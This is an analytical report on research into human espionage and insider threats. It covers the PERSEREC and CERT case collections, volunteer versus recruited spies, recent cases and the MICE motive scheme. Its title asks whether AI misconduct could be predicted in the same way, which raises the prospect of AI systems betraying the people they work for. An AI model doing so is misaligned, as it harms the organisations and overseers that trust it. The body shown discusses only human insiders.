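# Who betrays trust, and how they come to do it: research on spies and other insiders, and whether AI misconduct could be predicted in the same way

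## The case collections and how they were made

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's information, systems or premises. Nearly all insiders do their jobs honestly, but a few deliberately use their access to harm the organisation or country that granted it, by passing secrets to a foreign government, wrecking a computer system, taking designs to a competitor or stealing money. Researchers call this betrayal of trust. Since the 1980s they have assembled hundreds of cases, mostly American, to find out which trusted people betray that trust and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

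Most conclusions in this research rest on two collections of cases. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Department of Defense, keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage since 1947. The CERT Program, a computer-security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected cases of several kinds of insider crime since 2001. Each collection has its own rules for which cases to include, and much of what the data appear to show depends on those rules.

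### The Walker ring and the founding of PERSEREC

American authorities arrested eleven citizens for espionage in 1985, a record for one year. John Walker's case provoked the most outrage. He was a Navy radioman with access to codes who had spied for twenty years and ran a ring of accomplices. A commission under General Richard Stilwell then examined security practice in the Department of Defense. It found little research on the subject and recommended that the department pay for some. PERSEREC, the department's center for personnel security research, opened in 1986.

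*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) lists three attempts from 1988 to collect data across spy cases, which hardly anyone had done at the time, though there were many books about spies. The Defense Intelligence Agency tabulated 54 cases with a link to the Department of Defense. Sandia, working for the Department of Energy, reviewed 111 cases, 92 of them American. The Air Force studied 23 of its own personnel, but the study's author found no characteristics that would pick out a future spy and suspected that many had spied simply because they had the chance.

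Between 1983 and 1998, interviewers for a government project called SLAMMER questioned convicted spies, often in prison, and some of their friends, relatives and colleagues. They also gave many of the spies psychological tests. The interviews and tests could have supplied information that press cuttings lack, but the interviewers asked different prisoners different questions, under varying conditions and without strict definitions. Herbig and Wiskoff judged that these flaws had devalued the results.

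PERSEREC chose breadth over depth and set out to record every publicly known American spy of the period in a uniform format. It has published four open reports on the results. For the first, *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, Wood and Wiskoff (1992) considered more than 150 candidates, kept 117 and recorded 56 variables for each. Herbig and Wiskoff wrote the second report ten years later. Herbig wrote the third, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), and the fourth, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017).

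| Report | People | Period | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Wiskoff, 1992 | 117 | 1945–1990 | First version, three entry criteria |
| Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002 | 150 | 1947–2001 | Wartime cases moved out, plea bargains added |
| Herbig, 2008 | 173 | 1947–2007 | Unregistered foreign agents added, comparison by date of first espionage |
| Herbig, 2017 | 209 | 1947–2015 | Analysis of five types of espionage |

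For the second report, the compilers moved spies of the Second World War out of the main database and into a separate file, so that the main one would cover the Cold War and its aftermath. The 1992 tables include 14 people who began spying in the 1940s and the 2002 tables include five, so the compilers probably added more than 33 new people as the total rose from 117 to 150.

### Who counts as a spy

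Espionage, as Herbig and Wiskoff break it down, takes several steps. The spy obtains national defence information, usually but not always classified, either directly or through an accomplice. The spy then makes contact with somebody who wants it, and hands it over. The database includes people whom the authorities stopped before the last step, and it does not require a conviction. Five criteria govern entry, and the 2002 report gives the number of people who came in under each of the four that then existed:

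1. A court convicted the person of espionage, conspiracy or attempt, or the person admitted intending to spy (114 people).
2. The person faced prosecution for espionage but committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over (4).
3. Clear evidence of espionage existed but no prosecution followed, because the person defected, died early in the investigation, received immunity or left service quietly (14).
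4. Clear evidence existed, and the person faced espionage charges but bargained them down to a lesser offence such as mishandling documents (18).
5. Prosecutors charged the person as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and there is evidence that he or she collected information and passed it, or tried or meant to.

Herbig added the fifth criterion in 2008 because prosecutors had come to use the law on unregistered agents more often for much the same conduct as espionage. That law requires less proof than the espionage statutes, which require strict proof of what the accused knew and intended.

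Several of the criteria leave room for judgement. The compilers excluded people who had taken classified papers but showed no sign of wanting to pass them on, so they had to judge people's intentions from newspapers and court papers. Herbig and Wiskoff admit that this is difficult and that the offenders "may not even know themselves" what they intended.

The database also includes people who were not insiders in the strict sense. Of the 141 people in the 2002 report whose clearance status the compilers knew, 37 held no security clearance while they spied. Some were former employees who sold documents they had kept or information they remembered. Others had never had access. Andrew Daulton Lee, for example, delivered material to the Soviets that his friend Christopher Boyce had taken from a defence contractor's vault. A security officer can learn something from cases like Lee's about the people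 around an employee, but they are weak evidence about how trusted employees come to spy.

### From press cuttings to variables

Several coders worked on the database over the years, using newspapers, magazines, biographies and other researchers' case histories. They looked for some missing facts in federal agencies' classified files, but kept the database almost entirely to open material so that PERSEREC could publish its findings. They used a detailed codebook to code five groups of variables: biography, employment and clearance, the act of espionage, motivation, and consequences.

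One variable records whether each person volunteered to spy or was recruited. Volunteers, the larger group, approached the recipient themselves. The coders divide recruits into those brought in by a foreign intelligence service and those brought in by relatives or friends.

The coders recorded details that can change over a life, such as marital status or employer, as they stood when the espionage began. They entered "yes" for drinking, drug use and foreign relatives only when they had definite information, so the published figures for these are better read as minimums. Payments are not adjusted for inflation, because many of the sums were only the government's guess at what it could prove in court.

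The gaps are largest for recent and obscure cases. Herbig could not establish the education of 27 of the 67 people who began spying after 1989, and 13 of those 27 were naturalised citizens who may have gone to school abroad. The 2017 report finds that recent spies are better educated than earlier ones, but its education figures for recent spies cover only the other 40.

Herbig groups people in both reports by when they began to spy, reasoning that the circumstances of the time help shape the decision. The three cohorts in the 2017 report are 1947–1979 (68 people), 1980–1989 (74) and 1990–2015 (67). The 1980s have their own cohort because so many people started then and because they were an unusual group, with many young servicemen who failed at their first attempt.

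Sorting spies by start date leaves the more recent periods less complete because more of their spies are still undiscovered, as Wood and Wiskoff had already pointed out. Between the 2008 and 2017 reports, the earliest cohort gained two people, the 1980s cohort gained four and the latest gained thirty, some of whom had begun spying in 2008 or earlier. The share of the latest cohort who had received no payment fell from 81 per cent of 37 people in the 2008 report to 68 per cent of 67 people in the 2017 report. A trend based on so few people can shift that much as new cases are added.

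### What prosecutors and lawmakers did to the numbers

The meaning of "espionage" widened too. Herbig distinguishes five types. Classic espionage is passing controlled defence information, usually classified, to a foreign government. The other four are leaking secrets to the press or public, as Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden did; acting as an agent of a foreign government; breaking export control laws; and economic espionage, which mainly concerns companies' trade secrets. One person can commit several types. Classic espionage accounts for 94 per cent of the first cohort, 95 per cent of the second and 78 per cent of the third.

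So roughly one in five of the most recent group committed an offence that the earlier data would hardly have included. Leakers are not paid by a foreign power, and people who export restricted parts may never have held a government job. Some of the differences between Cold War spies and later ones must therefore come from the mixture of offences, so the classic cases are the best starting point for a like-for-like comparison.

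Herbig and Wiskoff call prosecution policy the main factor in the apparent rise and fall of American spying. For much of the Cold War the government preferred to remove spies quietly, since a trial might expose secrets. William Weisband, who had told the Soviets that American codebreakers were reading their cables, spent only a year in jail, for contempt of court, because prosecutors would not reveal the cables as evidence. A secret 1954 agreement let the CIA alone decide whether to report crimes by its own people to the Justice Department, until President Ford ended it in 1976. The Carter administration then began to prosecute spies, and Congress passed laws in 1978 and 1980 that made it easier to watch suspects and to protect secrets in court.

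Sixty-two arrests followed in the 1980s, which the press called the decade of the spy. More Americans may well have tried to spy in those years, but the government had also become more willing to prosecute, and the database cannot show how much each contributed to the increase in arrests. It also cannot show whether the early cases include few CIA officers because few of them spied or because the government was reluctant to try those who did.

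### The CERT collection

CERT came to the subject from computer security. According to *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006), it began a joint project with PERSEREC in 2001 and the Insider Threat Study with the US Secret Service in 2002. For that study, behavioural psychologists from the Secret Service and technical specialists from CERT analysed about 150 incidents that occurred between 1996 and 2002 in critical infrastructure, which includes banking, telecommunications and government. They read the case documents and interviewed people involved in each incident, whereas PERSEREC's coders worked from published accounts and did no interviews.

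Much of this work dealt with sabotage. Band and colleagues define insider IT sabotage as malicious acts by an insider whose main aim is to damage some part of the organisation or harm a particular person. A fraudster, by contrast, wants money and may hope that nobody notices any damage. The study covered 49 sabotage cases, but even with interviews, some of the files had too little detail to trace how events developed over time.

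The collection then grew quickly. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Fourth Edition* (2012) drew on more than 700 cases. CERT's *Insider Threat Database Structure*, an appendix to its handbook of the same year, sorts the cases into IT sabotage, fraud, theft of intellectual property and national security espionage, and limits entry to cases in which a US court had found the insider guilty. The guide's sixth edition, from 2019, cites more than 1,500 cases. By the seventh edition, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) counted more than 3,000.

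That increase does not necessarily mean that crime by insiders doubled in two years. Under the 2021 rule, the collection includes people found liable in a civil action as well as those convicted of a crime. The guide's list of incident types now includes misuse of access, workplace violence and unintentional incidents, and its definition of insider threat also covers unintended harm. An employee who exposes customer records by mistake has not betrayed anyone's trust in the sense that PERSEREC studies, so the figure of 3,000 overstates the evidence on deliberate betrayal. The number of usable incidents is also smaller than 3,000. The guide used 1,314 incidents for its chart of incident types, 1,179 for its estimates of financial loss and 1,515 for its breakdown of victims by industry.

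In that last chart, finance and insurance make up 28 per cent of the victims and public administration 20 per cent. Banks audit their accounts and have reason to call the police, but when a small firm quietly dismisses a thief, there is no court record and the theft never enters the collection. The finance figure is therefore not good evidence that bank employees are unusually dishonest.

Outsiders can check PERSEREC's cases more easily than CERT's. PERSEREC prints the names of the spies it studies, so anyone can look them up and dispute the coding, although the database itself is restricted. CERT's early files contain information that is not public, so Band and colleagues do not name the saboteurs.

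### Known offenders and everybody else

Both collections are good for describing offenders who were discovered. They can show how common a feature is among these offenders, and whether volunteers differ from recruits or soldiers from civilians. They can also provide well-documented exceptions, a few of which are enough to refute a claim about all spies.

How the collections describe a typical spy depends on who was caught, and when. In the 1992 data, the median age was 23 for spies caught before they could pass anything and 31 for those who succeeded, so a period with many failed attempts will make the typical spy look younger. The collections also leave out spies who were never caught and those whose cases remain classified.

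A security officer wants to know something else: how likely an employee with a certain trait is to betray the organisation. Write B for betrayal and T for the trait. The collections give an estimate of P(T | B), the share of known offenders who have the trait. What the officer needs is

P(B | T) = P(T | B) × P(B) / P(T).

P(B) is the base rate, the share of all employees who commit the act in a given period, and P(T) is the share of all employees who have the trait. Researchers cannot estimate either share from a file that contains only offenders.

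Herbig and Wiskoff make one comparison with the general population. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of their spies and, by the census figure they use, 3.8 per cent of the population. The right comparison would be with people who had access to secrets, among whom the share of naturalised citizens could be higher or lower than 3.8 per cent. Their comparison also doesn't measure P(B), which must be tiny, since the Department of Defense had 4.3 million security clearances in force in 1985, the year of the eleven arrests.

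The compilers were cautious about what their cases could show. Herbig and Wiskoff write that there is no "typical spy" and keep to simple frequencies and cross-tabulations. Band and colleagues call their models descriptive, and the last of their seven research recommendations is to collect better information on base rates.

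## How betrayal begins: volunteers, recruits and first contact

Volunteers look for someone to spy for, while recruits start spying because someone approached them. Many security rules deal with approaches from foreigners, for example by having employees report suspicious contacts and warning them before they travel. These rules do little about an employee who decides alone to spy and then looks for a buyer.

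### A modest majority

Herbig's 2017 report shows who made the first approach for 207 of the 209 people it covers. The percentages in this table are shares of each cohort.

| Espionage began | Volunteers | Recruited by a foreign service | Recruited by a friend | Recruited by a relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 34 (51%) | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 (64%) | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| 1990–2015 | 39 (59%) | 16 | 8 | 3 |
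| All | 120 (58%) | 57 | 22 | 8 |

Most known American spies volunteered, but the majority is small. In the first cohort, volunteers outnumbered recruits by only one.

Foreign services made the approach in 57 of the 207 cases, just over a quarter. They recruited 39 per cent of the first cohort, 20 per cent of the second and 24 per cent of the third. The higher figure for the first cohort may partly reflect where its members began spying. Of the 66 whose starting place Herbig could establish, 27 began outside the United States. Twenty of those began in Western Europe, where many dealt with Soviet or East European contacts. In the third cohort, only 18 per cent began abroad.

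Friends and relatives brought in the other 30 recruits, as happened with John Walker's accomplices in the Navy ring. Because a ring may contain several recruits but only one founder who volunteered, counting operations instead of people would probably show a larger share of volunteers.

Herbig's 2008 report found that about two thirds of the spies who had begun since 1990 were volunteers, as Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported at the time. The 2017 report added thirty people to that group and put the share at 59 per cent.

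Volunteers may also be easier to catch. An undercover officer can pose as a foreign official and answer a volunteer's letter, but would find it much harder to fool a recruit whom the foreign service has chosen and met in private. If so, volunteers make up a smaller share of all spies than of known spies, and could even be a minority of all spies. Nobody can measure the difference without knowing how many spies have gone undetected.

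### Embassies, go-betweens and the internet

The compilers also recorded how the volunteers made contact. They know the route for 107 of the 120.

| Route of first contact | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign embassy | 17 | 28 | 13 |
| Foreign agent | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Go-between | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Internet | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Volunteers with a known route | 33 | 45 | 29 |

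The most common way to volunteer in every period was to telephone or walk into an embassy. Herbig writes that 39 per cent of the volunteers of the 1980s did this, but that figure in her table is a percentage of all offenders, including recruits. Among volunteers whose route is known, the share was 52 per cent before the 1980s, 62 per cent during them and 45 per cent afterwards. Other volunteers approached a "foreign agent", which in the table usually means a military intelligence official or an attaché, but almost none did so after 1990.

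The internet figure is less certain. Herbig's table gives six internet contacts since 1990 and eight by other methods, but her text gives eight and six, so she probably swapped the numbers in one place. It is also unknown how ten of the 39 recent volunteers made contact. Still, the increase in internet use is clear enough, since only one earlier volunteer had used it.

Contact over the internet can develop gradually, as it did for Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman on an American destroyer. No recruiter had sought him out when, late in 2000, he emailed Azzam Publications, a London-based website that promoted violent jihad, to order videos. His first messages were about payment and shipping. He then wrote to the people behind the site about his enthusiasm for their cause, and described how frightened officers had been after the bombing of the USS Cole. British police later found a plan of his battle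 group's movements on a disk in the home of the site's founder, and prosecutors traced it to Abujihaad, who held a Secret clearance. He was arrested in 2007, more than six years after the first emails and some time after he left the Navy with an honourable discharge. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison for disclosing classified information. The judge set aside a second conviction, for material support to terrorists.

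Some entries under "other" barely resemble an offer to spy. John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of physics at the University of Tennessee, ran a laboratory that worked on drones under an Air Force contract. He employed a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student on the project despite warnings that this was illegal, and took documents about the research to China. He received four years in prison for breaking export controls and other offences. Nobody recruited Roth and he didn't approach a foreign service, so his case is poor evidence about how people volunteer as spies.

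Would-be spies also have more possible recipients than they once did. The Soviet Union and its East European allies accounted for 83 per cent of the first cohort's attempts and deliveries, 66 per cent of the second's and 13 per cent of the third's. Since 1990 China has been the recipient or target in 15 instances, Russia or the Soviet Union in nine and Cuba in seven. Americans have also made offers to friendly countries, such as France, Israel and South Korea, though not every country welcomed the offers. Watching only a few hostile embassies would therefore miss many of the places a volunteer might now approach.

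### Why the volunteers of the 1980s failed

The authorities stopped 9 per cent of the first cohort before they passed anything, 39 per cent of the second and 28 per cent of the third. Herbig attributes the second cohort's higher figure to young enlisted servicemen who volunteered in the hope of making money and usually failed. The foreword to *Treasonous Tides*, a history of espionage in the US Navy Department, similarly describes the typical naval spy as a young man short of money.

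The way volunteers make contact helps to explain their failures. The FBI watches the entrances of embassies of countries likely to seek American secrets and tries to tap their telephones. The press had reported this widely, yet volunteers relied on embassies more in the 1980s than in any other period. A volunteer also has to reveal who he is, or at least what he can supply, before he can be sure who is listening. When a foreign service makes the approach, its officers choose the person, the place and the moment. They also tend to choose older people. In an earlier count of 140 American spies, the median age at the start was 35 for recruits and 30 for volunteers.

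The contrast with the first cohort is probably overstated, however, because the government's early habit of removing spies quietly would have hidden failed attempts more easily than long betrayals. Some early volunteers who got no further than phoning an embassy may have lost their jobs without appearing in a newspaper, and so would be missing from the database.

Careers in espionage have also become shorter, which Herbig calls heartening for counterespionage. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent of the first cohort to 26 per cent of the second and 18 per cent of the third. The comparison between the first two cohorts is more reliable, because the third is the least complete and includes people who began too late to have spied for five years by 2015.

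### Nathan Laatsch and other recent cases

Nathan Laatsch pleaded guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government. He had worked in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, where he monitored the agency's systems for that kind of conduct. He joined in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance. In March 2025 the FBI learned that he had emailed a friendly foreign government to offer classified material, saying he disagreed with the values of the Trump administration. He opened the email by introducing himself as a DIA officer in a technical role, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, cites a Washington Post report that the country was Germany, but the U.S. government has not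 named it.

An FBI agent posing as a representative of that country then wrote to Laatsch. Belmore (2026) describes what followed in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*. Over about three days in late April, Laatsch copied classified information onto a notepad at his desk and carried the notes out. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park in northern Virginia, with a message explaining that the sample was meant to show the range of information he could access. A week later he asked for foreign citizenship in return for continuing to provide information. He carried out more notes hidden in his clothing, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May when he delivered them.

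No foreign government received anything from Laatsch. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. The court will sentence him on 27 January 2027.

In PERSEREC's terms, Laatsch looks like an intercepted volunteer. Like the servicemen of the 1980s, he made the mistake of identifying himself before he knew who would answer. He had no foreign handler whom a colleague might have noticed. He copied from a screen by hand, which would also have been hard for computer monitoring to detect because it leaves no record of a download or printout. The FBI caught him because it learned of his offer.

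Jareh Dalke, who also pleaded guilty, worked at the National Security Agency for less than four weeks in the summer of 2022. According to the Justice Department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 21 Years in Prison*, he tried to pass secrets to someone he believed was a Russian agent in August and September, after he had left the agency and monitoring at work could no longer have caught him. He was sentenced to 262 months in prison.

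Three more cases involved China. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, took bribes and supplied military information to someone he believed had links to the Chinese government. He was sentenced to seven years in prison, according to the Justice Department. Ron Hansen, a former DIA officer, received ten years for attempting to pass defence information, according to the Justice Department's *Former Intelligence Officer Convicted of Attempted Espionage Sentenced to 10 Years*. Joseph Schmidt, a former Army sergeant, pleaded guilty in June 2025 to attempting to deliver defence information and to keeping it without permission. He received four years, according to the U.S. Army's *Former JBLM Sergeant sentenced to four years in prison*.

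The latest plea came on 3 November 2026, when Abraham Lemma admitted conspiring to commit espionage for Ethiopia, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026). Lemma was an information technology contractor who had worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, the State Department and the Justice Department. He had not yet been sentenced.

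These six cases are too few to update the figure of 58 per cent, and they come from prosecutions that the government chose to bring and publicise. They do show that recipients still vary widely: China, Russia, Ethiopia and an American ally.

### Who spoke first, and who was already willing

In 150 of PERSEREC's 207 cases, or nearly three quarters, no foreign service made the first approach. An employer that looked only for foreign approaches would have found nothing at the start of these cases. It might have noticed something later, since many volunteers went on to meet handlers and receive money. To catch these cases at the start, it would have had to rely on the person's behaviour at work, on friends and relatives, or on counterintelligence officers who were watching the recipient.

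Volunteers and recruits are harder to tell apart than they appear in the figures, because a person may be willing to spy long before anyone asks. Val LeTellier, a former CIA operations officer who recruited about a dozen foreign sources, recalls in *Red Flags Reimagined* (LeTellier, 2023) that many of his targets had already decided, consciously or not, to do anything that would improve their situation, including betraying their country. He learned to look for signs of this and to wait for an event that would push the target into acting. A researcher classifying cases from press reports would count such a person as a recruit, because the officer made the first approach.

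LeTellier's account is one recruiter's memory of people he picked because they seemed promising, so it can't show how many of the 57 Americans recruited by foreign services were already willing. If many were, the share of people who had made up their own minds is well above 58 per cent, and stopping one foreign approach might only have delayed the willing recruits until the next opportunity.

Recruits can also begin spying without knowing it. In Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*, Tom Røseth, an intelligence scholar at the Norwegian Defence University College, explains that recruiters do not always admit that they work for Russian intelligence, and that in Ukraine they have lured people into tasks that seemed unrelated to it. The handlers then use what the person has done as a threat. The approach in these cases comes well before any decision to betray, so a warning about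 foreign contacts could still help if it reaches people before they accept the first harmless-looking task.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, found a larger majority of insiders who acted on their own initiative in its *Insider Data Collection Study* (2013). In 76 per cent of about 120 British cases, the insider had joined honestly and later decided to misuse their access. Only 6 per cent had taken the job intending to do so, so checks on applicants' intentions would have found little in most cases.

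The British figure supports the idea that insiders often start on their own initiative, but it doesn't confirm PERSEREC's percentage. CPNI studied many kinds of insider act, including fraud and other abuses of an organisation's procedures. An employee who steals from the company doesn't need a foreign buyer and seldom needs anyone to suggest the theft, so a mixed set of cases should contain a larger share of self-starters than a set of spy cases.

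Research on spies in continental Europe has grown quickly, much of it from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). The agency's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022) covers 62 people involved in publicly known cases between 2010 and 2021. Courts had convicted 42 of them. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analysed convictions from the same years in a similar way to the American studies. The European offenders were also mostly middle-aged men, and most worked outside defence and intelligence agencies. Russia was by far the main instigator.

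FOI's 2026 study is larger, covering 70 people convicted in 20 countries between 2008 and 2024. Its researchers used open sources and interviewed prosecutors and journalists. They linked 47 of the 70 to Russia and six to China. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, a third worked with others, such as partners or colleagues, and the most common way of gathering information was photography, sometimes of things that were hardly secret, such as a parliament building or a shipment of military equipment.

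The FOI researchers also see a change in recruitment. Long-term infiltration continues, but intelligence services now also recruit people quickly for limited assignments and care little whether the police catch them. *Russia's low-level agents*, a study of 145 people whom Russia used for covert operations in Europe between 2022 and 2025, describes such agents as cheap and plentiful. They give Russia wide geographical reach and allow it to deny involvement.

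This does not necessarily contradict the American finding, even though the foreign service makes the first approach, because the work doesn't require an insider. A man who photographs a railway line for a fee needs no clearance, no employer's trust and no access that the public lacks, so Russia can recruit such people in large numbers. The European trend is a good reason to expect more recruits among spies in general, but it is weak evidence about whether an employee with access to secrets is more likely to receive an offer or to make one.

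## Motives and the MICE scheme

Spies risk going to prison and losing their careers, and often their families, whether they volunteer or are recruited. Intelligence officers usually explain why people take that risk with the acronym MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. Recruiters use it as a checklist of ways to win somebody over. Many people also treat it as a theory of why people spy, but it is much weaker for that purpose.

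### A recruiter's checklist

Jonna Mendez, a retired CIA officer, told the American radio news programme The World (2016) that the letters in MICE stand for points of leverage for turning a citizen into an informer. Burkett discusses each one in turn in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, an article in a CIA journal.

Money includes whatever money can provide, such as a child's education or a way out of an unpleasant place. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in 1953 so that he could support both a wife and a mistress. Ideology covers people who spy for a belief. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary for it. Compromise covers people who cooperate to avoid exposure or punishment after making a mistake or beginning an affair that a foreign service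 arranged. Ego is the wish to feel important, though the E can also stand for excitement. Burkett includes revenge under ego and gives the example of a military officer passed over for promotion.

Accounts of the scheme's origin conflict. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace its first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Chris Smith, in an article on why ordinary people become spies, writes that Levchenko was describing an American mnemonic. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, credits the FBI. Charney and Irvin write that MICE expresses conventional wisdom and is not based on research.

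In 1942 the Office of Strategic Services, the American intelligence agency of the Second World War, told its recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people. The recruiters, who worked largely in occupied countries, appealed to patriotism instead. During the Cold War that advice lost most of its force. Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, explain that intelligence officers learn to bring money into a relationship as early as they can. A payment against a signed receipt looks like a contract, and officers can control money more easily than an agent's beliefs or grudges, which are also less stable. A payment may therefore reflect the handler's training as much as the agent's wishes.

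A recruiter only needs to know what will persuade a particular person to spy. A theory of why people spy has to explain why that person would accept an offer that a colleague with the same salary and debts would refuse. It also has to cover volunteers, who make up more than half of the known American cases and decided to spy before any recruiter tried to persuade them.

### Where the seven categories fit

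PERSEREC needed categories of motive that would fit every case in its database, including those of volunteers. Wood and Wiskoff used six in 1992. By 2017, PERSEREC had replaced ideology with divided loyalties and separated thrills from recognition, bringing the total to seven.

| PERSEREC category | What it covers | Place in MICE |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Financial need, debt or greed | Money |
| Divided loyalties | Commitment to another country or cause above the United States | Ideology, but wider |
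| Coercion | Blackmail or other pressure from someone else | Compromise |
| Recognition or ego | Wish for reward or respect for one's talents | Ego |
| Thrills | Enjoyment of danger or of beating the system | Unclear, unless E means excitement |
| Disgruntlement | Resentment at one's treatment, usually at work | Unclear, sometimes under ego |
| Ingratiation | Wish to please a relative, friend, lover or handler | None |

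The category of divided loyalties includes people with no particular doctrine. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal in New Jersey, grew up in British Palestine and fought for Israeli independence. Between 1979 and 1985 he let an Israeli official photograph classified documents in his basement, and he took no money. He was helping a country he felt attached to, and at his sentencing he said he had not thought his actions would harm the United States.

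Other cases are harder to classify. In August 1987 the Army demoted Daniel Richardson from tank instructor to tool room manager because he was always late. Shortly afterwards he telephoned the Soviet embassy and offered to sell defence information. William Kampiles, a junior CIA employee, had failed to become a case officer, someone who recruits and runs spies. He stole a classified document and sold it to the Soviets in Greece, expecting the KGB to recruit him so that he could confess to the CIA and work as a double agent. Both men asked for money, but Taylor and Snow attribute Richardson's offer to a grievance and Kampiles's to fantasy. Nathaniel Nicholson spied to help his imprisoned father, which fits none of the four MICE motives.

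Charney and Irvin treat disgruntlement, ingratiation and thrills as refinements of ego. This lets MICE cover those motives, but it makes ego a very broad category. If ego means only recognition, it was the main motive of two of the 209 people in the 2017 data. Adding thrills brings the number to four, adding disgruntlement brings it to 31, and adding ingratiation brings it to 50. Charney and Irvin also suggest that money and ideology may be ways of expressing ego, which leaves only coercion outside it. Ego then accounts for 204 of the 209, so the label barely distinguishes one spy from another.

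### The main motive, person by person

Herbig assigns each person one main motive, either the only one the coders found or the one they ranked first among several.

| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) | 102 (49%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) | 52 (25%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) | 27 (13%) |
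| Ingratiation | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) | 19 (9%) |
| Coercion | 5 (7%) | 0 | 0 | 5 (2%) |
| Thrills | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 0 | 2 (1%) |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

The percentages for each cohort are Herbig's. She adds rounded figures together, so a few are a point too low.

Money was the main motive of almost half the people in the database and the most common one in every period. Its share rose and fell partly with the number of servicemen. Herbig and Wiskoff found that, among spies with a single motive, three quarters of those in the military but only a quarter of the civilians said they had spied for money. Taylor and Snow found that 71 per cent of enlisted spies had acted for money alone, and they point to the lower ranks' poor pay before the pay rises of the early 1980s. Many young servicemen tried to spy in the 1980s, whereas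 civilians make up three quarters of the latest cohort, so money would probably have become a less common motive even if soldiers' and civilians' reasons had stayed the same.

Loyalty to another country or cause has become much more common as a main motive. Herbig suggests that easier travel and communication help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. She also notes that the database now covers more kinds of offence. Naturalised citizens do not account for the whole increase, because divided loyalties also became more common among native-born Americans. They were the only motive or one of several for 10 of the 62 who began offending in the 1980s (16 per cent) and 13 of the 44 who began later (30 per cent).

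This growth would have surprised people in the 1990s. William Webster, as director of central intelligence, told a reporter that every traitor he knew of since 1986 had acted only for money. Taylor and Snow wrote in 1997 that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive. They were describing the spies the authorities had caught by then, many of them from the unusual group of the 1980s.

Coercion is rare in the data, though it is prominent in films and was in Cold War security training. It was the main motive of five people, all of whom began before 1980. Herbig explains that foreign services lost their two most common threats, which were to harm relatives behind the Iron Curtain and to expose a person's homosexuality. But she dates that change to the 1990s, and coercion was already absent as a main motive in the 1980s cohort. The fall of the Berlin Wall therefore can't explain the initial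 decline, though it can help explain why coercion has not returned.

Recruiters' preferences may partly explain why so few known spies were blackmailed. Burkett writes that coerced agents are often angry and do only enough to escape punishment, and that CIA training discourages the method. Taylor and Snow found four cases of blackmail, dating from 1951 to 1984, among 139 American spies. These figures don't show how often blackmail was tried, because they leave out everyone who refused or reported an attempt.

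### How 55 per cent became 28

Herbig also counts every motive the coders recorded, including those ranked second or third. She writes in the executive summary that money was a motive for 28 per cent of the people who began since 1990. In the table behind that figure, 28 per cent is money's share of all the motives recorded for these 67 people, or 37 out of 134. Money can be recorded only once per person, so it was a motive for 37 of the 67 people, or 55 per cent.

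| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Motives recorded | 100 | 129 | 134 |
| Money as a share of motives | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| People with money among their motives | 41 (60%) | 58 (78%) | 37 (55%) |
| People with money as their only motive | 20 (29%) | 26 (35%) | 7 (10%) |

A motive's share of all recorded motives is a poor measure of change because the number of motives per person has grown, from about 1.5 in the earliest cohort to exactly two in the latest. If the coders had found one more motive besides money for everybody, money's share would have dropped even though just as many people were motivated by it. The proportion of people motivated by money has fallen steeply since the 1980s but is only slightly lower than it was before 1980.

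The same correction makes the other motives look more common. Since 1990, divided loyalties have played some part for 45 per cent of people, ingratiation for 33 per cent, disgruntlement for 30 per cent and recognition for 27 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because most people had several motives.

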